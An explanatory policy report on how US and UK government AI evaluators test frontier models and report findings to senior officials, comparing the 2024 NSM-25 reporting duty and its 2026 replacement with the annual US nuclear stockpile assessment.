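# How government AI evaluators report to senior officials

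## Government AI evaluators and the officials they report to

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models also test them, but governments want their own results because presidents, ministers and agency heads must make decisions that depend on them, such as whether to warn hospitals and power companies about a new kind of attack, whether to let a department buy a model, and how hard to press a developer to withhold one. Hardly any of these officials will read the test logs. They read a report instead, which can be accurate throughout and still omit the fact they needed to make the decision.

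Government AI evaluators test frontier models, which are general-purpose models that perform close to the best available at the time. An evaluation is a planned test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do.

### From access to report

In both the United States and the United Kingdom, government evaluators can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access, which it does under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, agreed to show the American evaluator their major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a further voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. The White House's order, *Promoting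 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could fail in several ways, including by leaving too little time to identify the risks.

Test results depend partly on which version of the model the testers receive. Developers normally release a model with safeguards meant to stop harmful use, such as training that leads it to refuse certain requests or a separate filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Testers need a version with the safeguards off or loosened to measure the model's underlying ability. They leave the safeguards on and try to get past them when they want to know how well the public is protected. The same model can produce an alarming result in the first test and a reassuring one in the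 second, so a reader needs to know which version was tested to interpret a score.

The testers then set tasks. In a cyber test, they might build a practice network with known weaknesses and count how often the model breaks in. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do through tools, prompts, time or further training. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed when it can run code and try again. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers stopped too early. A finding is therefore a result that bears on a risk, stated with the conditions under which the testers obtained it.

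The evaluator tells the developer about its findings, ideally while there is still time to change the model. The developer may respond with a mitigation, which is a measure meant to reduce the risk, such as a filter, a repair, retraining or restricted access. It may also decide that the risk is tolerable and release the model unchanged. The evaluator can test any mitigation to see how much it helped. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The account that a senior official will see is written last, often months after the release.

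### The American center and its three names

The main American evaluator is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", though for now the new term covers exactly the same technologies, as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By 12 October the unit had become the Center for Advancing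 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI is still the handiest label for all three periods, and the center's 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still uses that name.

The center kept much of the original institute's role when it was renamed. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a senior Biden official calling the institute the "primary port of call for U.S. AI developers". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed center as industry's primary point of contact for testing. The center's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also examine foreign models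 for hidden backdoors and other security flaws.

The director of the US center for AI safety formally reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. By late 2026, this reporting line had become less clear in practice. The Associated Press reported in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the center had no permanent director, that the head of NIST was filling in, that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

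CAISI cannot compel developers to do anything. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other frontier companies, and the White House expressly stated in its June 2026 order that the new scheme does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The administration did separately require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that power rests with officials well above the people who run the tests.

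### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also dates from November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to ministers. It can write directly to the prime minister, as it did in a letter to Andy Burnham dated 29 November, which his office published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

The institute has more money than CAISI but no more authority over developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

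Events in autumn 2026 showed the limits of access that depends on goodwill. In September the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the US, but the Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, noted that British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on other people's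 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The law on access may change. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro) quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying that Narayan's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Later that month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Access still depended on consent in mid-November, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote.

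### The agencies that test in secret

Evaluators cannot run some tests in the open because scoring them requires secret knowledge. An examiner judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is sound has to know the right answer and hold the clearance to use it. In the United States, that expertise is in the Department of Energy, mainly in its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The comparable body for cyberattacks is the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency within the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The NSA works on these questions through its AI Security Center.

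The White House (2024) assigned testing tasks to the NSA and the Energy Department in a memorandum that has since been rescinded. The NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was to build facilities that could securely receive companies' models and run both automated tests and tests by human specialists. It had to complete a first nuclear and radiological evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. It also had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more capable. That last requirement made elicitation part of the mandate, which matters because an adversary who obtained a model could also train it further.

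In June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the two agencies and others to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These partnerships may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weak points. The published text no longer mentions nuclear-related testing of frontier models by the Energy Department, although it provides for a classified annex. In the separate order of the same month, the White House made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Models with this designation are marked for early government access, which their developers may refuse.

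The NSA's director reports to the Secretary of War and the NNSA's head reports to the Secretary of Energy, so findings about a model's hacking ability and findings about its nuclear knowledge go to different secretaries. Unless someone combines the findings sooner, only the White House receives both.

### The record, the feedback and the summary

None of these bodies can order a fix or stop a release based on its own tests, but they can report in writing to people with more authority. They produce three kinds of document about the same model, and confusing these documents causes trouble.

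The technical record of an evaluation is for other specialists. It should contain what they need to repeat or dispute the test: the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the transcripts. The record is long, and parts of it may be dangerous to circulate because a transcript of a successful attack shows readers how to carry it out.

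Feedback to the developer is shorter and more urgent. Its readers are the engineers who can still change the model, and they want to know where the filter failed and how to reproduce the failure. Feedback also goes out of date quickly, because once the developer fixes the flaw, it describes a version of the model that no user will encounter.

The periodic summary is for a senior official and covers many models, typically over a year. An evaluator cannot produce it by compiling the year's feedback to developers, because that feedback does not cover what happened after the developer received it. Shortening the technical records is not enough either, because someone cutting forty pages to a paragraph drops the test conditions first, and without them a finding is only a score.

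How much an evaluator publishes does not determine how well it informs senior officials. It can continue to brief the White House in detail after it stops publishing, or publish every technical report without giving the President a usable summary.

### What the summary has to answer

A summary for a senior official has to cover what the testers found, what anyone did about it and whether that worked, and how far the official can trust the tests. The 2024 memorandum required CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to cover all three in its annual report to the President.

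An honest report of findings includes what evaluators could not test. Access is voluntary, so developers can decline to take part, and an official could easily mistake the absence of findings for a clean result. Reporting on fixes requires a second measurement. Knowing that a developer added a filter does not help a minister much until somebody has attacked the filter and counted how many attempts got through.

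How far test results can be trusted is the hardest point for evaluators to summarize, because it concerns their own work. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods would check only whether the agent had booked the right flight. It could pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, and nobody would know without looking at every step it took.

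Suppose a national security adviser receives a one-page report on two new AI models, Larch and Rowan. In simulated attacks on a water utility, Larch broke in eight times out of ten and Rowan twice. The adviser tells water companies to block Larch and lets a federal department buy Rowan, which is a sensible response to those results. But the page omits that Larch's developer has since added a filter, and that only one attack in ten succeeded on a retest. Rowan's developer has changed nothing. The page also omits that Rowan's score came from two days of testing without the software tools a real attacker would use, and that the testers privately regarded two out of ten as a minimum. If the page had described the fixes, the adviser would have learned that the known danger from Larch had shrunk. If it had also described the methods, the adviser would have learned that nobody yet knew how dangerous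 Rowan was, and that ten attempts are too few to show how Larch's filter would hold up against a patient attacker.

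## The 2024 US memorandum: an annual report to the President

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25. It told federal agencies how to use AI for national security and how to manage its dangers. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, a legal analysis of its prospects under President Trump, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies. One of these, the roughly hundred-word section 3.3(e)(v), required CAISI to send the President a three-part annual report.

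### The three parts of the report

The findings had to come from safety assessments of frontier models that CAISI had carried out or that others had shared with it. A classified NSA cyber test or a developer's own test therefore counted once CAISI had the results. Biden also defined AI safety broadly enough to cover accidents and unintended behavior as well as deliberate misuse. But CAISI only had to summarize the findings, so it could have submitted a page on general trends without naming any models or saying how many it had tested. It also didn't have to list the models that developers had declined to submit.

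CAISI had to state whether it had "deemed risk mitigation necessary to resolve any issues" and give its conclusions about how well any mitigations had worked. This suits the simple case in which a developer adds a filter and CAISI then attacks it. If the developer refused to act, CAISI could report that a fix was necessary and say nothing more, because there would be no mitigation to assess. If the developer made a fix but never gave CAISI the new version, any conclusion about how well it worked would depend on what the developer said, and CAISI had no duty to tell the President so. "Resolve" is also a strong word for what most filters do. The filter on the imaginary model Larch still let through one attack in ten, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether that resolved the issue.

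The part on methods is the shortest. CAISI had to summarize the adequacy of the "science-based tools and methods" behind the assessments. A similar phrase appears in the US statute on the yearly assessment of nuclear weapons. Biden did not define adequacy, and a test can be adequate in one sense but not in another. Adequacy could mean that the tasks resembled real attacks, that the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or that they had made enough attempts for the numbers to be trusted.

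By 22 April 2025, three months before the first report was due, the memorandum required CAISI to publish guidance for developers on how to measure dangerous capabilities and test whether mitigations work. CAISI also had to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. If this had gone to plan, CAISI would have had a standard for judging its own work, but a weak one because CAISI would have written it.

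### The Energy Department's version

In section 3.3(f)(iii)(B), Biden gave the Energy Department a similar duty for nuclear and radiological risks. The two reports had the same deadline and nearly the same structure, but had to cover different things.

| | CAISI's report | The Energy Department's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | A summary of assessments that CAISI ran or received, with no stated period | A concise summary of each evaluation the department ran in the past 12 months |
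| Fixes | Whether CAISI judged mitigation necessary, and how well any mitigation worked | A recommendation on whether corrective action is necessary |
| Methods | A summary of their adequacy | A concise statement on their adequacy |
| Readers | The President, through the national security adviser, and other agencies as appropriate | The President, through the national security adviser |

The most important difference is what each report had to include about fixes. CAISI had to report which fixes it had judged necessary and which had worked, while the Energy Department had to recommend whether anyone should act. The President can accept a recommendation, reject it or leave it unanswered, and others can later look up which he did. CAISI's statement that it had deemed a fix necessary required no reply. But the Energy Department never had to report whether the corrective action it had recommended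 the year before had worked. An official deciding what to do about a dangerous model would want both the recommendation and the retest, and neither report had to contain both.

The memorandum gives no reason for the difference. One plausible explanation is legal authority. Biden specified that corrective action included whatever was needed to protect "restricted data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. If a model can produce such information, the department has a legal duty to address the problem in addition to describing the danger. CAISI worked through voluntary agreements and had no comparable statute behind it. Legal authority is only a partial explanation, though, because Biden did let CAISI recommend mitigations to developers but did not require it to repeat them to the President.

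Unlike CAISI, the Energy Department also had to summarize *each* evaluation from the preceding year. A reader who knew how many evaluations the department had run could therefore check whether its report left any out, which was not possible with CAISI's report.

### How results were to reach the President

The annual report was the last stage of a longer process. CAISI first had to seek voluntary access to at least two frontier models before their release, also by 22 April 2025. It was to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. It then had to give feedback to the developer, to other agencies where appropriate, and to the national security adviser, the President's senior aide on security matters. The adviser would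 therefore hear about individual models well before the annual report arrived.

The sentence on feedback is ambiguous. CAISI had to share the risks it identified and "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment", which could mean that the feedback had to arrive before release, or only that it had to cover fixes the developer should make before release. A developer in a hurry would prefer the second reading, because it would allow CAISI to send its comments after release.

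Any other agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with CAISI within 30 days of finishing. This rule would have made CAISI's summary government-wide. But it had an exception for classified and controlled information, and the nuclear results and the best cyber results were likely to be classified. Because CAISI led the unclassified testing, it might have received only an outline of the most important findings.

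Some evidence suggests that agencies worked together on testing. In November 2024, NIST announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), led by CAISI, to bring together testers from across the government. This working-level group had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, but that doesn't show that its members met the 30-day deadline.

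Both annual reports then had to pass through the national security adviser. A good argument for this route is that the adviser's staff could compare the cyber findings with the nuclear ones and with the feedback they already had on particular models, and call in the agencies if the accounts conflicted. But it also gave one office control over what the President saw. Biden set a deadline for CAISI to submit its report but none for the adviser to pass it on. The formal duty also belonged to the Commerce Department, "acting through" the institute, so the testers' superiors could edit the report before it left the department.

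### What the duty left out

Suppose CAISI had reported in July 2025 that Larch needed a better filter. By July 2026 the developer has released two newer models, and CAISI writes about those. The memorandum did not require CAISI to return to Larch, which thousands of customers may still be using. The finding would disappear from the President's reports even though nobody had fixed the problem or decided to accept it. CAISI could have prevented this, though the memorandum did not require it to, by giving each finding a status, such as open, fixed and retested, partly mitigated, accepted or unknown, and carrying it forward until somebody closed it.

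The memorandum also did not require anyone to specify who would follow up, or by when. Even without the power to order a repair, the government could have made one of its own officials responsible for asking again in three months. Elsewhere in NSM-25, Biden set similar requirements for the government's own use of AI. Each agency covered by the rules had to have a chief AI officer with primary responsibility for managing that use. Agencies also had to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, update the national security adviser on it, and set up a process for waiving the normal safeguards. The memorandum did not assign a responsible official or require a running list for dangerous findings about frontier models.

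The lack of a definition of adequacy would have mattered less if someone outside CAISI had reviewed its methods, but the same unit would design a test, run it and tell the President whether it was adequate. A unit that has spent a year building a test, and needs next year's budget, has reasons to call it adequate, though CAISI's staff probably understood the test's flaws best and may well have been candid about them. An outside reviewer could have asked whether another month of elicitation would have changed the result.

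Congress and the public would not have received a copy, so they could not check what the report said or whether CAISI had written one.

A yearly report is also limited because frontier models can change a great deal in a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center that would give emergency assessments directly to the President and the National Security Council. By its estimate, the center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with the $10 million CAISI has. Biden's feedback rule met part of the same need at much lower cost, but only for models that CAISI had tested before release.

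### The case for a short clause

There are decent reasons for keeping such an instruction short. CAISI was less than a year old when Biden signed the memorandum, and methods for testing frontier models were changing quickly. A detailed template written in October 2024 could easily have locked in the wrong categories. Biden required "at minimum" one report, so CAISI could send more, and a report could cover more than the three required subjects. The adviser's staff could also have asked for a table of open findings by email.

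Confidentiality is a stronger reason, at least for leaving out Congress and the public. Developers were giving access voluntarily, and a company that expected its model's weaknesses to come up in a congressional hearing might stop. NIST's (2026) slides for its advisory committee describe agreements under which developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards, and the two sides share results confidentially. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. A private report to the President fits such agreements much better than a public one.

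None of this explains why the status of each finding is missing. A word or two beside each one would not have deterred developers or committed CAISI to a particular test method, and it would have made the report more useful to a busy President. The same is true of naming an official to follow up. Brevity is a good reason to leave out a template, but not to leave out a list of what is still unresolved, since that list would be short anyway.

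### The first deadline passes

CAISI's first report and the Energy Department's first assessment were due on 21 July 2025, 270 days after Biden signed the memorandum. By the same day, under a separate instruction from Biden, seven departments and other bodies, including Commerce and Energy, each had to give the President a detailed account of everything they had done under the memorandum. All nine documents were to go to the President through the same adviser.

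By then Biden had been out of office for six months. On his first day back, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that required Biden's officials to write NSM-25, but he left NSM-25 in force. Three days later he signed a new order on AI. As reproduced by CustomsMobile, it required the national security adviser and two other White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The adviser, who was due to receive the annual reports, therefore also had to review the policy that required them.

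Observers at the time could not tell what would happen to the reporting duty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025) suggested that the administration might keep most of NSM-25 but cut its reporting requirements. Shaw thought that the testing provisions might survive because they imposed nothing on private companies. He pointed out that Trump could tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of NSM-25 without formally repealing anything.

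There is no public evidence that CAISI or the Energy Department delivered a report. This is weak evidence that they did not, because the reports were confidential and nobody had to announce them. The public record might look the same whether CAISI delivered a thorough report on time, an official told it not to deliver one, or the deadline passed unnoticed in the weeks after Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute.

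The NIST slides, from March 2026, when NSM-25 was still in force, match CAISI's evaluations to the aims of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, such as keeping national security tests up to date and publishing evaluations of Chinese models. This suggests that CAISI took its priorities from the newer document, but the slides are weak evidence of whether it had also met its older obligation, because a presentation to an advisory committee would naturally feature the current President's plan.

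President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, according to a dated copy of the White House memorandum that replaced it. The second round of reports was due by 21 July, about six weeks later. The reporting duty therefore lasted just over nineteen months, and only one round of reports came due in that time.

### What replaced it

The replacement, NSPM-11, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet issued with it, gives two reasons: NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged agencies to depend on single suppliers. Neither reason concerns the annual reports, which may have ended only because the whole memorandum was rescinded.

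Section 5(f) of the White House memorandum is the closest equivalent to the old section on methods. It required the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The methods had to go to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, and then be published "where appropriate". It is unclear whether they were submitted on time.

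Section 5(f) improves on NSM-25 by requiring agencies to show their methods to someone else before using them, and the public may eventually see those methods too. Under NSM-25, CAISI would have assessed its own methods after using them. But the reviewers under section 5(f) are White House officials rather than independent scientists, and the memorandum sets no criteria for their review. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the President later whether the methods worked.

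The larger difference is in the methods' purpose. NSPM-11 covers AI used by the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability, for example, means performing as required "without failure, under given conditions". CAISI's report was about what a model might do no matter who used it. A model that writes working attack code whenever an authorized officer asks would do very well on reliability and steerability, but the same result would be alarming in a report on misuse by the public.

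Commentators have disagreed about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies. In a separate assessment in the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump had brought it in-house.

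Horowitz is probably right about the agencies' own use of AI, where both presidents wanted trustworthy systems and accountable commanders. Nguyen's account needs a qualification, because testing of the AI that agencies planned to use was already in-house. Biden had left it to each agency and had expressly kept CAISI out of judging whether a system suited a national security purpose. NSPM-11 removed the instruction to test frontier models for dangers to the country at large and to tell the President the results. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains CAISI. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, dealt with frontier models' cyber abilities.

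Other parts of NSPM-11 may restore some reporting on risk. Trump ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, which is to have its own "implementation and reporting requirements". Both are due by 3 September 2026. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize analyzing foreign AI that threatens the United States. The new policy covers the government's own systems, and the intelligence work covers foreign technology. The President may now receive a yearly account of the dangers in American frontier models, but the published text of NSPM-11 does not require one.

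The memorandum contains one strict reporting rule. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head can allow an exception for up to a year. The agency head must personally report the exception in writing to the President's science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days. Each exception therefore has a named official and an end date, neither of which Biden ever required for a dangerous finding about a frontier model.

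## The annual assessment of the US nuclear stockpile

The duty that Biden gave CAISI in 2024 resembles one that American weapons scientists have had since the 1990s. Every year, they report on whether the country's nuclear weapons are still safe and would still work. They have to judge this without exploding any, because the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, after about 1,000 tests.

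Other tests cannot fully replace a nuclear explosion. A modern warhead contains a nuclear explosive package, in which a first nuclear explosion sets off a second, larger one. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that parts of this process occur only inside a nuclear explosion, so engineers cannot test them piece by piece. Data from past nuclear tests is of limited help, because most of those tests measured broad results such as the size of the blast. AI evaluators have a similar problem. They cannot let a model attack a real water company, so they have to judge what it could do from how it performs on a practice network.

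President Clinton set up the annual assessment in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he said he would be prepared to leave the treaty, in consultation with Congress, if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told him that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The annual report was therefore meant to inform a particular decision from the start, which CAISI's reports never were. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the reports continued, and in 2002 Congress required them by law.

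### How the wording compares

The statute requiring the annual assessment was 50 U.S.C. 2525 for years, until U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved it to section 6117 of Title 10. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, makes four people responsible for the assessment. Three are the heads of the national security laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the explosive packages, and Sandia, which is responsible for other parts, such as those that arm and fire the weapon. The fourth is the Commander of US Strategic Command, who plans how the military would use the weapons.

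Each official who assesses the stockpile must report the results and decide whether underground tests are "necessary to resolve any issues identified in the assessments". The laboratory heads must add "a concise statement regarding the adequacy of the science-based tools and methods" they used. The wording is the same in the last printing of the U.S. Code under the old section number.

Biden used all of that phrase about adequacy in the Energy Department's AI duty and most of it in CAISI's. CAISI also had to say whether mitigation was necessary to resolve any issues identified in the assessments, which matches the statute word for word. Biden's reporting clauses were probably borrowed from the statute, particularly as the Energy Department's own laboratories write the stockpile reports. But the clauses do not cite the statute, so this is only an inference from the wording.

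The word "resolve" fits the statute better than it fits AI filters, because a nuclear test could settle a doubt about whether a weapon works.

The statute also requires an official who thinks a test is necessary to name the specific test and explain why nothing else would do. The official must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary, and say how ready the country is to carry them out. Laboratory heads must judge whether the factories' tools are good enough to find and fix problems. Every report must discuss anything that made it harder for its author to judge accurately. Under such a clause, CAISI would have had to tell the President if a developer had allowed it only two days with a model.

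The statute does not define adequacy either. Laboratory officials told GAO that, in practice, the directors consider whether their laboratories can continue to assess the weapons effectively, which does not require them to answer every question that might arise. Officials at Los Alamos said that difficulty in investigating a suspected defect could show where the tools need improvement. This standard is loose, and the directors have not always agreed on whether their tools meet it.

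### One year's cycle

An assessment takes about 14 months and produces seven types of report. The deadlines below are those now in the statute.

| Who | Deadline | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory heads and the Commander | 1 December | Their own reports |
| Secretaries of Energy and Defense | 1 February | Comments, their conclusions about the stockpile, and any other information they think appropriate |
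| President | 15 March | Any comments, when forwarding everything to Congress |
| Laboratory heads and the Commander | 30 March | A briefing to the congressional defense committees, if the President has not forwarded the reports |

The secretaries must pass on each report "without change". They can tell the President that a laboratory director is wrong, but they cannot edit the director's report. The President must then forward what he received. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes the same practice. CAISI's report had no such protection from its superiors in the Commerce Department, and no fallback if the national security adviser withheld it. All the stockpile reports are classified, however, so the public cannot check how well their protection works.

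GAO followed the whole 2005 cycle. Laboratory staff began the technical analysis in December 2004 and finished in July 2005. Their report on each weapon type went through three to five drafts, with comments from the other laboratories, military groups and NNSA. NNSA told them not to use these reports to promote particular upgrades, facilities or technologies. A laboratory director who calls the methods inadequate also makes a case for a new supercomputer, so the instruction guards against a temptation to find fault, the opposite of the temptation CAISI would have faced.

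The directors then wrote their own reports, and NNSA left the format up to them. The Commander relied mainly on a team of outside experts, many of them retired from the laboratories or the armed services. This team holds a week-long conference each year and writes a report in which it points out where it disagrees with the laboratories. In his own report, the Commander states whether his confidence in the reliability of each weapon type has risen, fallen or stayed the same, which officials can use without understanding the physics.

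By mid-October all four reports were ready. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, took until the end of February to finish an executive summary and a joint letter for the secretaries to sign. Officials at NNSA and the laboratories doubted that the summary was worth the wait, and one complained that it restated technical information instead of putting it in context. But congressional staff and a former National Security Council official said it helped them identify issues and compare conclusions from one year to the next.

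That year's summary for the President also included disagreements. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over how adequate their tools were, and the laboratory directors and the Commander differed over the long-term need for nuclear testing. An agreed text would probably have obscured both disagreements. The rule against changes does not cover the summary, which goes through three levels of review where officials address policy concerns, but anyone who doubts the summary can check the originals in the same package.

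A laboratory director can write freely to the President but can still have reasons to please NNSA, because NNSA comments on drafts of the technical reports and grades the laboratories' performance. The *FY2007 LLNL PER*, an evaluation of Livermore as a contractor, credited the laboratory with completing all its assessment work on time or early.

Officials told GAO that if a weapon developed a problem that only a nuclear test could resolve, they would notify the secretaries, the President and Congress immediately rather than wait for the annual report. They would first consider replacing components, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some weapons or approving an exception to the military requirements, which means accepting a known shortfall.

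### The internal challenge teams

The laboratories largely assess weapons that they designed themselves, so the statute requires each laboratory head to appoint a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. These teams review and challenge the laboratory's assessment, whereas a red team in AI testing usually attacks a model. They give their findings to the laboratory head, who must summarize and discuss them in the report that goes to the President.

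Laboratory officials told GAO that red team members could interview employees without warning managers. Some members had retired from the laboratories, and officials thought this made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or collect data, so they could point out a weak assumption in a calculation but not test it.

The statute also allows, but does not require, the head of NNSA to set up a "dual validation team" of experts from the design laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for a warhead. The team must have access to all data from past nuclear tests and stockpile inspections, make its own calculations and run its own experiments. This would be a much stronger check than a red team.

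The package for the President includes each director's summary of the red team's criticism of the director's own laboratory, but not the red team's report. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the red team's findings. Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely among their staff, so more people had a chance to notice if a director's summary understated the criticism.

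### Significant finding investigations

The laboratories' way of tracking suspected defects may be the most useful idea for AI evaluators. Each year, staff select weapons from the active stockpile at random, take them apart, inspect them and test them in laboratories or in flight, using mock weapons. If they find a problem that may need more testing and analysis, they open a "significant finding investigation" to establish what caused the problem, how many weapons have it, and how it affects their performance, safety and reliability.

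NNSA tracks these investigations through quarterly reports. The laboratories' technical reports describe how the investigations affect each weapon, and each laboratory head must summarize every investigation that was "initiated or active during the previous year" and for which the laboratory is wholly or partly responsible. A problem discovered in 2023 and still under investigation in 2025 therefore has to appear in each year's report. If the laboratory closes the investigation halfway through a year, the next report must still include it.

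Neither the statute nor GAO's 2007 audit specifies who closes an investigation or what evidence they need. Presumably the laboratory must at least have established the defect's cause, extent and effect. An investigation could close without anyone repairing the weapons, because the laboratory might conclude that the defect was harmless or the military might accept it. A President would need to know whether the defect had been repaired, judged harmless or accepted, but the statute's requirement for a "concise summary" does not guarantee that information.

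Even so, a rule like this would have kept the imaginary model Larch in CAISI's reports as long as its weak filter was under investigation.

The laboratories' technical reports also detail any backlog of inspections and its effect on the assessment. NNSA officials said that limitations at the production plants, particularly the Pantex Plant in Texas, had added to the backlog. Readers can therefore tell weapons that passed inspection from those still awaiting it. An AI evaluator could similarly list the models that developers declined to submit and explain how their absence affects its assessment.

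### Margins and uncertainties

Scientists who cannot test a weapon need another way to express how sure they are that it will work. In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began to develop a method called the quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. Goodwin and Juzaitis, associate directors at the two laboratories, set it out on the laboratories' behalf in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (2003).

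Experts begin with a "watch list" of the factors most critical to a weapon's operation. For each factor, they decide what counts as acceptable behavior and where failure begins. They then calculate the margin (M), the distance between the expected performance and the failure threshold, and the uncertainty (U) in that distance. The confidence ratio is M divided by U.

For example, if the first explosion in a warhead must deliver at least 100 units of energy to set off the second, and simulations predict 130, the margin (M) is 30. If the scientists think they could be wrong by 10 units, allowing for errors in both the prediction and the threshold, the uncertainty (U) is 10 and the ratio of M to U is 3.

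The next year, a study of aging shows that one of the materials behaves less predictably than expected. The simulations still predict 130 and the threshold is still 100, but U has doubled to 20, so the ratio has fallen to 1.5. The true margin could now be as small as 10 units, compared with 20 the year before. The weapon may not have changed. A report that gave only its expected performance would read the same in both years, even though the case for relying on the weapon had weakened.

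The ratio also helps managers decide what to do. They could pay for experiments that bring U back down to 10, or replace parts to raise M to 60. Either would restore the ratio to 3, but their costs would probably be very different.

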